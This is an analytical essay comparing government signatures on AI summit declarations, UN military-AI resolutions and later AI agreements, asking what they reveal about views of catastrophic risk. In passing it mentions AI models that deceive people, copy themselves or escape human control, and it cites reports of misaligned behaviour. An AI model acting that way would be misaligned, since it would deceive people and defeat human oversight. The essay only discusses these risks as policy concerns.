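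China's refusal in Seoul attracted attention because, according to news reports, the text called for humans to stay in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. About two months later, on 16 November 2024, Xi and Biden met in Lima and affirmed the same principle, according to the White House's account, so China had probably objected to something else in the Seoul text, or to the forum. The two governments had also discussed AI and its risks directly that May, in formal talks in Geneva a week before the AI Seoul Summit.

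At A Coruña, Spain, governments considered 20 principles covering human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. Governments would also share information about how they oversee such weapons, but only "where consistent with national security". The REAIM (2026) document describes the benefits of military AI, such as better protection of civilians, before the risks.

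Only 35 of the 85 countries present had signed the A Coruña Declaration when the summit ended on 5 February. RSIS counted 40 by the end of the month, and *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, now lists 45. RSIS doubts whether there will be another summit in the series.

The list of 45 matches the AI summit lists poorly. It has 18 of the 28 original Bletchley states, including Britain and Türkiye. The ten missing are Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Israel, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and the United States. Five of the 45 are on none of the four AI summit lists: Ecuador, Georgia, Ghana, Pakistan and Panama. For Ghana and Pakistan in particular, being on the list of 45 is better evidence of interest in AI governance than anything in the AI summit records.

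The General Assembly had voted on three related resolutions two months earlier, on 1 December 2025. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* gives the votes.

| Resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Notable votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against: United States, United Kingdom, France, Russia |
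| AI in the military domain | 167 | 5 | 5 | Against: United States, Russia. Abstained: Saudi Arabia |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against: United States, Russia. Abstained: China, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye |

In the first resolution, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" be maintained over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution, although in 2022 they had jointly pledged to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected more to the surrounding text than to the demand for human control. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) opens by reaffirming that eliminating nuclear weapons is the "only absolute guarantee" against their use, and states that rely on those weapons for deterrence tend to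 resist such statements. China did not vote against the resolution.

The second resolution did little more than arrange informal discussions in Geneva, but the United States' *Explanation of vote* warned that the text could lead towards "a global governance regime" with centralised control over AI and American soldiers. It added that the United States would welcome discussions with other nations "outside the UN". REAIM is outside the UN, yet the United States did not endorse the A Coruña text three months later, so its objection seems to have been broader than its diplomats suggested.

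India's explanation was narrower. It voted for the same resolution in committee that November but abstained on two paragraphs, because it does not accept that human rights law creates obligations in armed conflict (India's Permanent Mission to the UN's *India's Explanations of Vote* (2025)). A summit list cannot show a partial objection like this, because a government must either sign the whole text or stay off the list.

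Support for the autonomous weapons resolution changed little the following year, when 163 states backed it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

None of these votes is a good test of a government's view of catastrophic risk from frontier AI. A state could consider autonomous weapons useful and still fear a model that escapes human control, or the reverse. The nuclear resolution comes closest because an AI error in a command system could cause harm on a very large scale. But it concerns how armed forces use AI, while the Bletchley and Seoul texts are about what general-purpose models can do.

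### The Shanghai organisation and the San Francisco Declaration

In 2026 China and the United States each brought a group of states into its own AI agreement. On 16 July, 29 countries agreed to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, an intergovernmental body that will have its headquarters in Shanghai. China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed it a year earlier. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, calls the agreement a treaty, so it is a more serious legal step than signing a summit statement.

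AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) names Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders of the Chinese-led body, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Belarus and Venezuela are on none of the four summit lists, and Russia and Cuba are only on New Delhi's. Brazil also agreed to the Bletchley Declaration and has a member on the International AI Safety Report's panel, so it joined the Chinese-led body without leaving the British-led one. It is unclear whether India, Saudi Arabia or the UAE is among the twelve Asian founders.

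China says the organisation will promote international cooperation and global governance. Those aims could include work on catastrophic risk, but it is unclear whether the founding agreement mentions such risk. China's 2023 initiative emphasised equal access to AI much more than catastrophic risk, and most of the founders AsiaOne names have no frontier AI developers. If the organisation works mainly on access, membership will be weak evidence of a government's view of extreme risk.

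The American-led text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, followed on 15 November. Its ten signatories are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom. All ten take part in Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on chip supply chains.

The declaration is mainly about economic security. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), the partners agreed to treat protecting critical technology supply chains as a shared task, amid competition with China. Combs describes an effort to stop the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. In a text about supply chains, "misuse" more likely refers to technology that reaches the wrong buyer, though it might include a terrorist's use of a powerful model. Times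 of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) refers in its headline to "super intelligence supply chains", where superintelligence is something the partners want to be able to build. It is unclear whether the declaration itself mentions catastrophic risk.

Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the newspaper of China's science ministry, accused the declaration's signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" in the name of security. Beijing had made the same complaint before Bletchley, but the complaint has a stronger basis this time because the signatories had organised around supply chains that exclude China.

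All ten signatories except Qatar had also signed at Bletchley. Britain and Japan signed the San Francisco Declaration and the Paris Declaration on loss of control and weapons within a week of each other, so they treated supply chain security and frontier risk as compatible subjects. The United States and India signed only the San Francisco Declaration. That is consistent with a preference for agreements about who has the technology over agreements about how dangerous it is, but two texts are not enough to establish this, and the United States had its own reasons to avoid a declaration written by other governments.

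A small group of allies can address extreme risk when its members want to. In October 2023, two days before Bletchley, the G7 published a code of conduct that asks AI developers to look for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. The ministers at Seoul did not name self-replication until seven months later. The United States, then under Biden, helped write the code.

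### Six governments compared

In the table, "for or absent" means that the state neither voted against the resolution nor abstained. "Not against" also allows for an abstention.

| Choice | United States | China | United Kingdom | India | Saudi Arabia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | Backed | Backed | Commissioned | Backed | Backed | Backed |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Declined | Backed | Commissioned | Backed | Backed | Backed |
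| UN scientific panel, February 2026 | Against | For | For | For or absent | For or absent | For or absent |
| UN resolution on nuclear command, December 2025 | Against | Not against | Against | Not against | Not against | Not against |
| UN resolution on military AI, December 2025 | Against | For or absent | For or absent | For or absent | Abstained | For or absent |
| Military AI text, A Coruña, February 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
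| World AI Cooperation Organisation, July 2026 | No | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

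## How far the signatures measure agreement on catastrophic risk

Most of the signatures on the four lists are on texts that do not raise the subject of catastrophic risk.

| Text | Catastrophic or severe risk named? | Action on it promised? | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Yes, "catastrophic" harm | Joint research and cooperation, with each country writing its own policies | 28 (29 with New Zealand) |
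| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Yes, "severe" risks, with examples | Work on shared thresholds, with the aim of having proposals ready before Paris | 27 |
| Paris Statement, 2025 | No | No | 58 on 11 February |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | No | No | 90 |

The Seoul text is the most specific about danger and the only one China did not sign. The New Delhi text has more than three times as many signatories as Seoul's and mentions no catastrophic or severe risk.

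Of the 98 states on at least one list, only 30 signed a text that names either kind of risk, and 26 of those signed both. The lists provide no evidence of the other 68 states' views on catastrophic risk.

Even for the 30, the signatures are hard to interpret as opinions about catastrophic risk. A government that feared catastrophe might have signed the first two texts and refused the others as too weak, while a sceptical one might have done the reverse. The United States and the United Kingdom signed both texts that name the risk, refused one that doesn't, and then endorsed another that doesn't. No view of catastrophic risk explains that record, even one that changed between summits. Scholars and officials have offered three main explanations of what the signatures reflect.

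### A consensus that formed and then broke down

Sunak called Bletchley a "landmark achievement that sees the world's greatest AI powers agree" on the urgency of understanding the risks, the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade reported. The UK government said the declaration had established "shared agreement and responsibility" on frontier AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote for RUSI that the summits were meant to build on this agreement, but that Paris revealed "deep fractures in international AI governance". Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist, saw a major shift in Paris from risk and safety towards opportunity and national self-interest, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*.

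The Seoul summit is the best evidence for this account. Within seven months of signing a general warning at Bletchley, 25 of the 28 states there signed a text about models that deceive people, copy themselves or help terrorists make weapons. A government that had signed at Bletchley only out of politeness would have had little reason to go further. After Seoul, new governments took office in London and Washington, a French government with other priorities hosted the next summit, and the thresholds disappeared from the agenda.

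The British and American refusals to sign the Paris Statement are poor evidence that the consensus on catastrophic risk broke there, because the statement contained no warning about catastrophe for them to reject. Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary at the time of the refusal, said that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", as quoted by Ó hÉigeartaigh. Other governments' continued support for the International AI Safety Report suggests that they remained interested in the risk too. Only the United States seems to have changed its position.

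China's record also fits this explanation poorly, because China did not sign at Seoul, nine months before the supposed break. In 2024, Chinese scientists and standards bodies paid more attention to extreme risks, and the government continued to support the report. This is evidence against a change of mind after Bletchley, though it does not rule one out.

A more basic objection is that there was never much of a consensus. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025), who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that policymakers were embarrassed to endorse fears of human extinction but afraid to dismiss them, so they adopted the "malleable term" AI safety, which let them work on cyberattacks and disinformation while placating people with more extreme fears. He gives no evidence of what the policymakers privately thought, and the Seoul ministers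 were more explicit about loss of control than this tactic required. But he is right that governments with quite different fears could sign the Bletchley wording.

The governments involved probably did reach a limited agreement in 2023 that the danger was real enough to study, and most of them probably still hold that view. But they are no longer willing to work on it together at the summits.

### Wording cut to win signatures

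On this explanation, a host that wants a long list of signatories must remove anything a government might object to. Sharma (2026) wrote in *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, for the Indian think tank the Takshashila Institution, that "pitching a large tent generally comes at the cost of incessant dilution." He thought broad and generic wording was inevitable because 89 parties had to agree. Anda Bologa, in CEPA's *AI Summitry*, called the breadth of the New Delhi list "by design", because the text is built around playbooks and guiding principles that create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability. The Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw came close to confirming the motive when he said the declaration's publication was delayed to maximise the number of signatories (AFP, carried by Bahrain's Daily Tribune).

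Russia and Ukraine could both endorse the New Delhi Declaration while at war with each other because it contains almost nothing for either to dispute. The more demanding text at Seoul may also explain why China did not sign there, though nobody outside the Chinese government knows whether the wording was the reason.

The explanation is weaker on catastrophic risk itself, because there is no sign that India ever had a clause on it to remove. The draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 10 February 2026, ten days before Vaishnaw spoke of maximising the number, had no such clause. India might have left the subject out from the start because it expected objections, which would still fit the explanation, but it might also just have wanted a text about development.

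The French had reason to leave catastrophic risks out of the Paris declaration even without pressure from other governments. According to Transformer, Anne Bouverot, who organised the summit for Macron, had dismissed these risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. The United States reportedly insisted that the text not mention existential risk, but refused to sign even after the subject was left out.

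The changes between the Paris and New Delhi declarations support the same conclusion. The Paris declaration had already left out catastrophic risk, and the later changes concerned other disputes, such as the role of the United Nations, whether or not India made them for Washington.

It is unclear whether naming catastrophic risk deters governments from signing. All 28 governments present at Bletchley, including China and the United States, agreed to a text that named it. The Bletchley list is short because Britain invited few countries. Later hosts invited far more, which may explain why the number of signatories in the table above seems to rise as the warnings disappear. Nobody has offered a text like Bletchley's to a hundred governments. The changes to the Bletchley draft show that language on risk can soften before a summit, but the final text still contained the word "catastrophic".

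### Relations with the host and the great powers

The remaining explanation is that governments decide whether to sign mainly based on who is asking and who else is signing. Britain is the usual example. The Oxford academics Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, in *The Paris AI Summit*, thought "strategic alignment with the US" was one of two reasons for its refusal to sign in Paris. Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance, in New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025), suggested more specifically that Britain followed the US because it was "likely fearful of losing U.S. engagement" with its AI institutes.

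Britain's record fits this explanation, since it matches the American one at every summit. The explanation also helps explain why both countries refused the Paris text, which had little on danger, but endorsed the New Delhi text, which had even less. Washington was courting India, and the Trump administration had no objection to the New Delhi text. China's absence from the Seoul list fits too, because the hosts had left China out of the leaders' session the day before. Russia could join the New Delhi list because India, unlike the three earlier hosts, was on reasonable terms with it.

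Ukraine's endorsement is harder to explain by relations between states. Nine days before it appeared on the same list as Russia, Ukraine abstained in the UN vote on the scientific panel because one of the proposed members was Russian. Good relations with India may have mattered more, or Ukraine may not have known who else would endorse the declaration. It may also have seen a difference between appointing a Russian to a body and signing the same declaration as Russia. The last explanation seems the most natural, and it implies that governments do not regard being on a list together as much of a relationship.

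Japan, South Korea and Australia all signed in Paris, though they depend on the United States at least as much as Britain does. This also counts against explaining Britain's refusal by its alliance with the United States. China endorsed India's declaration despite being India's "strategic adversary", according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). Tasioulas and his co-authors also attribute Britain's refusal to its existing preference for less precautionary regulation than the EU's, but the Paris Statement did not ask Britain to regulate anything.

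An analyst can nearly always find a friendship or quarrel between governments that would explain why a state signed or refused, so finding one is weak evidence that it was the reason. Such explanations are most convincing where there is separate evidence of pressure or exclusion, as there is for Britain in Paris and China in Seoul.

It is still the best of the three accounts for those cases. Dilution helps explain how so many governments could accept the New Delhi text, and the broken-consensus account is right about the change in Washington. Under all three accounts, the rise from 27 signatories to 90 does not mean that concern about catastrophic risk spread or collapsed.

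### Whether dropping the subject was a loss

Many safety researchers thought that leaving catastrophic risk out after Seoul wasted valuable time. Bengio wrote that the risks were close enough for leaders to take them "much more seriously" and that the Paris summit had "missed this opportunity", as quoted in Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a campaign group, told Transformer that the Paris text was "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". The forecaster Peter Wildeford wrote in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that a statement about "the wrong issues" had fractured the international community.

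Wildeford's argument is doubtful for the United States, because the administration reportedly demanded a text without existential risk and was unlikely to sign one that featured it. The argument that the summit wasted time is stronger. Governments had set themselves one task with a deadline, the proposals on severe risk thresholds, and the Paris Statement did not mention thresholds when that deadline came. That work also covered help with chemical and biological weapons, which matters whatever one thinks of the risk of human extinction.

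Among the critics on the other side, Tasioulas and his co-authors welcomed the change because it made room for sustainability, human rights, inclusivity and the future of work. They also noted that calls for regulation in the name of safety often come from large companies that would benefit if new rules kept competitors out. AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* goes further, arguing that AI executives talk about the end of civilisation to shift attention from the harm their products already do.

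Companies may well have such motives, but that does not settle whether the danger is real. The New Delhi Declaration contains no warning of extreme harm, yet Amba Kak, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, told AFP that its wide support showed it was "AI-industry approved", in a report published by Khaleej Times. If the industry is content both with declarations that mention extinction and with those that don't, it probably wants to avoid binding rules, which neither kind contains.

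MacCarthy partly undermines his own case. He calls fears of AI escaping human control "far-fetched" and a distraction, and he regretted that the United States and the United Kingdom had not signed in Paris, because he thought their signatures would have "cemented the marginalization" of such fears. But he also lists "real and urgent" risks that somebody has to manage at the level of the model, including amateurs developing chemical or biological weapons and AI systems with unprecedented capabilities for cyberattack. These were among the main concerns at Bletchley and Seoul, and the Paris Statement dropped them along with loss of control, so by his own standard it went too far. He also describes Seoul as concerned with safety "to the exclusion of almost all other AI concerns", although two of the three parts of the ministers' statement were about innovation and inclusivity.

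Bouverot's claim that there was no evidence is the most direct challenge, because if she was right, the subject deserved little time. Transformer replied that evidence of misaligned and deceptive behaviour was mounting, and the next International AI Safety Report found that the evidence for several risks had grown. Uncertainty about the likelihood of a disaster would still have been a reason to keep studying the risk, which was most of what governments had agreed to do.

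Cuéllar made a better argument for the change on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, saying that a broader agenda does not dilute AI safety and is necessary for building an agenda that the rest of the world can join. Countries with no frontier laboratory need some reason to attend. But broadening the agenda did not require the later hosts to drop the original subject. The Seoul ministers had already covered both severe risk and help for developing countries in one text, and every African state on the Bletchley list signed it.

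Ó hÉigeartaigh regretted what happened at the Paris summit but advised against putting extreme risk back on the agenda. He thought a summit in India that tried to cover extreme risk, inclusion and rapid growth together would produce watered-down results on all three. He preferred a separate process on security risks, led by technical experts, and expected the narrower focus to make it easier to win American support. The Paris Declaration of November 2026 is roughly the kind of text he had in mind, but it has only nine signatories, and the United States is not yet one of them.

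### What a signature can show

A government that signs a text warning of catastrophic harm shows that it is willing to acknowledge the danger in public. Officials in other capitals can then raise the subject without seeming eccentric, and critics can quote the text. When Transformer published the leaked Paris draft, it compared the draft with the warnings France had accepted at Bletchley and the thresholds governments had agreed to work on at Seoul.

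France's record also shows how little else a signature guarantees. France agreed in 2023 that AI could cause catastrophic harm and in 2024 that it could pose severe risks. In 2025, under the same president, it hosted a summit where, according to RUSI, banners promoted "AI Science, not Science Fiction". In November 2026 it signed a declaration on loss of control. These positions were all public, but judging France by any one of them would have been misleading.

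A signature does not show how much priority a government gives to the danger, because a government can sign whether it then spends a billion pounds on testing or nothing. It also does not show that the government would accept limits on its own companies or armed forces, since none of the four texts contains any. The QOSHE column *Who Can Break the AI Safety Deadlock?* (2026) called the New Delhi Declaration language that dozens of countries could sign up to "without changing a thing". The same is largely true of the Bletchley Declaration, although its language was much more alarming.

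The American endorsement in New Delhi might reveal "some openness to voluntary and non-binding cooperation", according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). That is a fair reading, but it is about the form of cooperation the US government will tolerate and doesn't show which dangers the government takes seriously.

Refusing to sign is even less informative, because some of the people most worried about catastrophe recommended it. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British AI Safety Institute, told Transformer that signing such an empty text would not serve the new American administration, and that if it declined, Britain should strongly consider declining too. Daniel Eth, who writes about AI risk, thought the United States should not sign a statement that sidestepped loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, in a reaction included in thezvi's *The Paris AI Anti-Safety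 Summit*. Neither government gave catastrophic risk as its reason, but if another government had refused on those grounds, its absence from the list would have looked the same.

Optimists such as Stuart Russell hope that weak texts will lead to binding law. Cuéllar cited the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as an example of progress that looks messy from the inside. The comparison is partly apt, because the protocol grew out of a vaguer convention that governments had adopted in 1985. But its binding limits followed that convention by about two and a half years, while the AI summits have produced no binding limits in the three years since Bletchley.

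The number of signatories may matter less than who they are. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that frontier AI comes almost entirely from the United States and "a little bit" from China, so nothing forces those two countries to coordinate with the rest of the world. If he is right, adding sixty more states to a declaration does little to reduce the danger, and an agreement between the two would do far more. Both have signed only one summit text that names catastrophic harm, the Bletchley Declaration, and the American administration that signed it has since left office.
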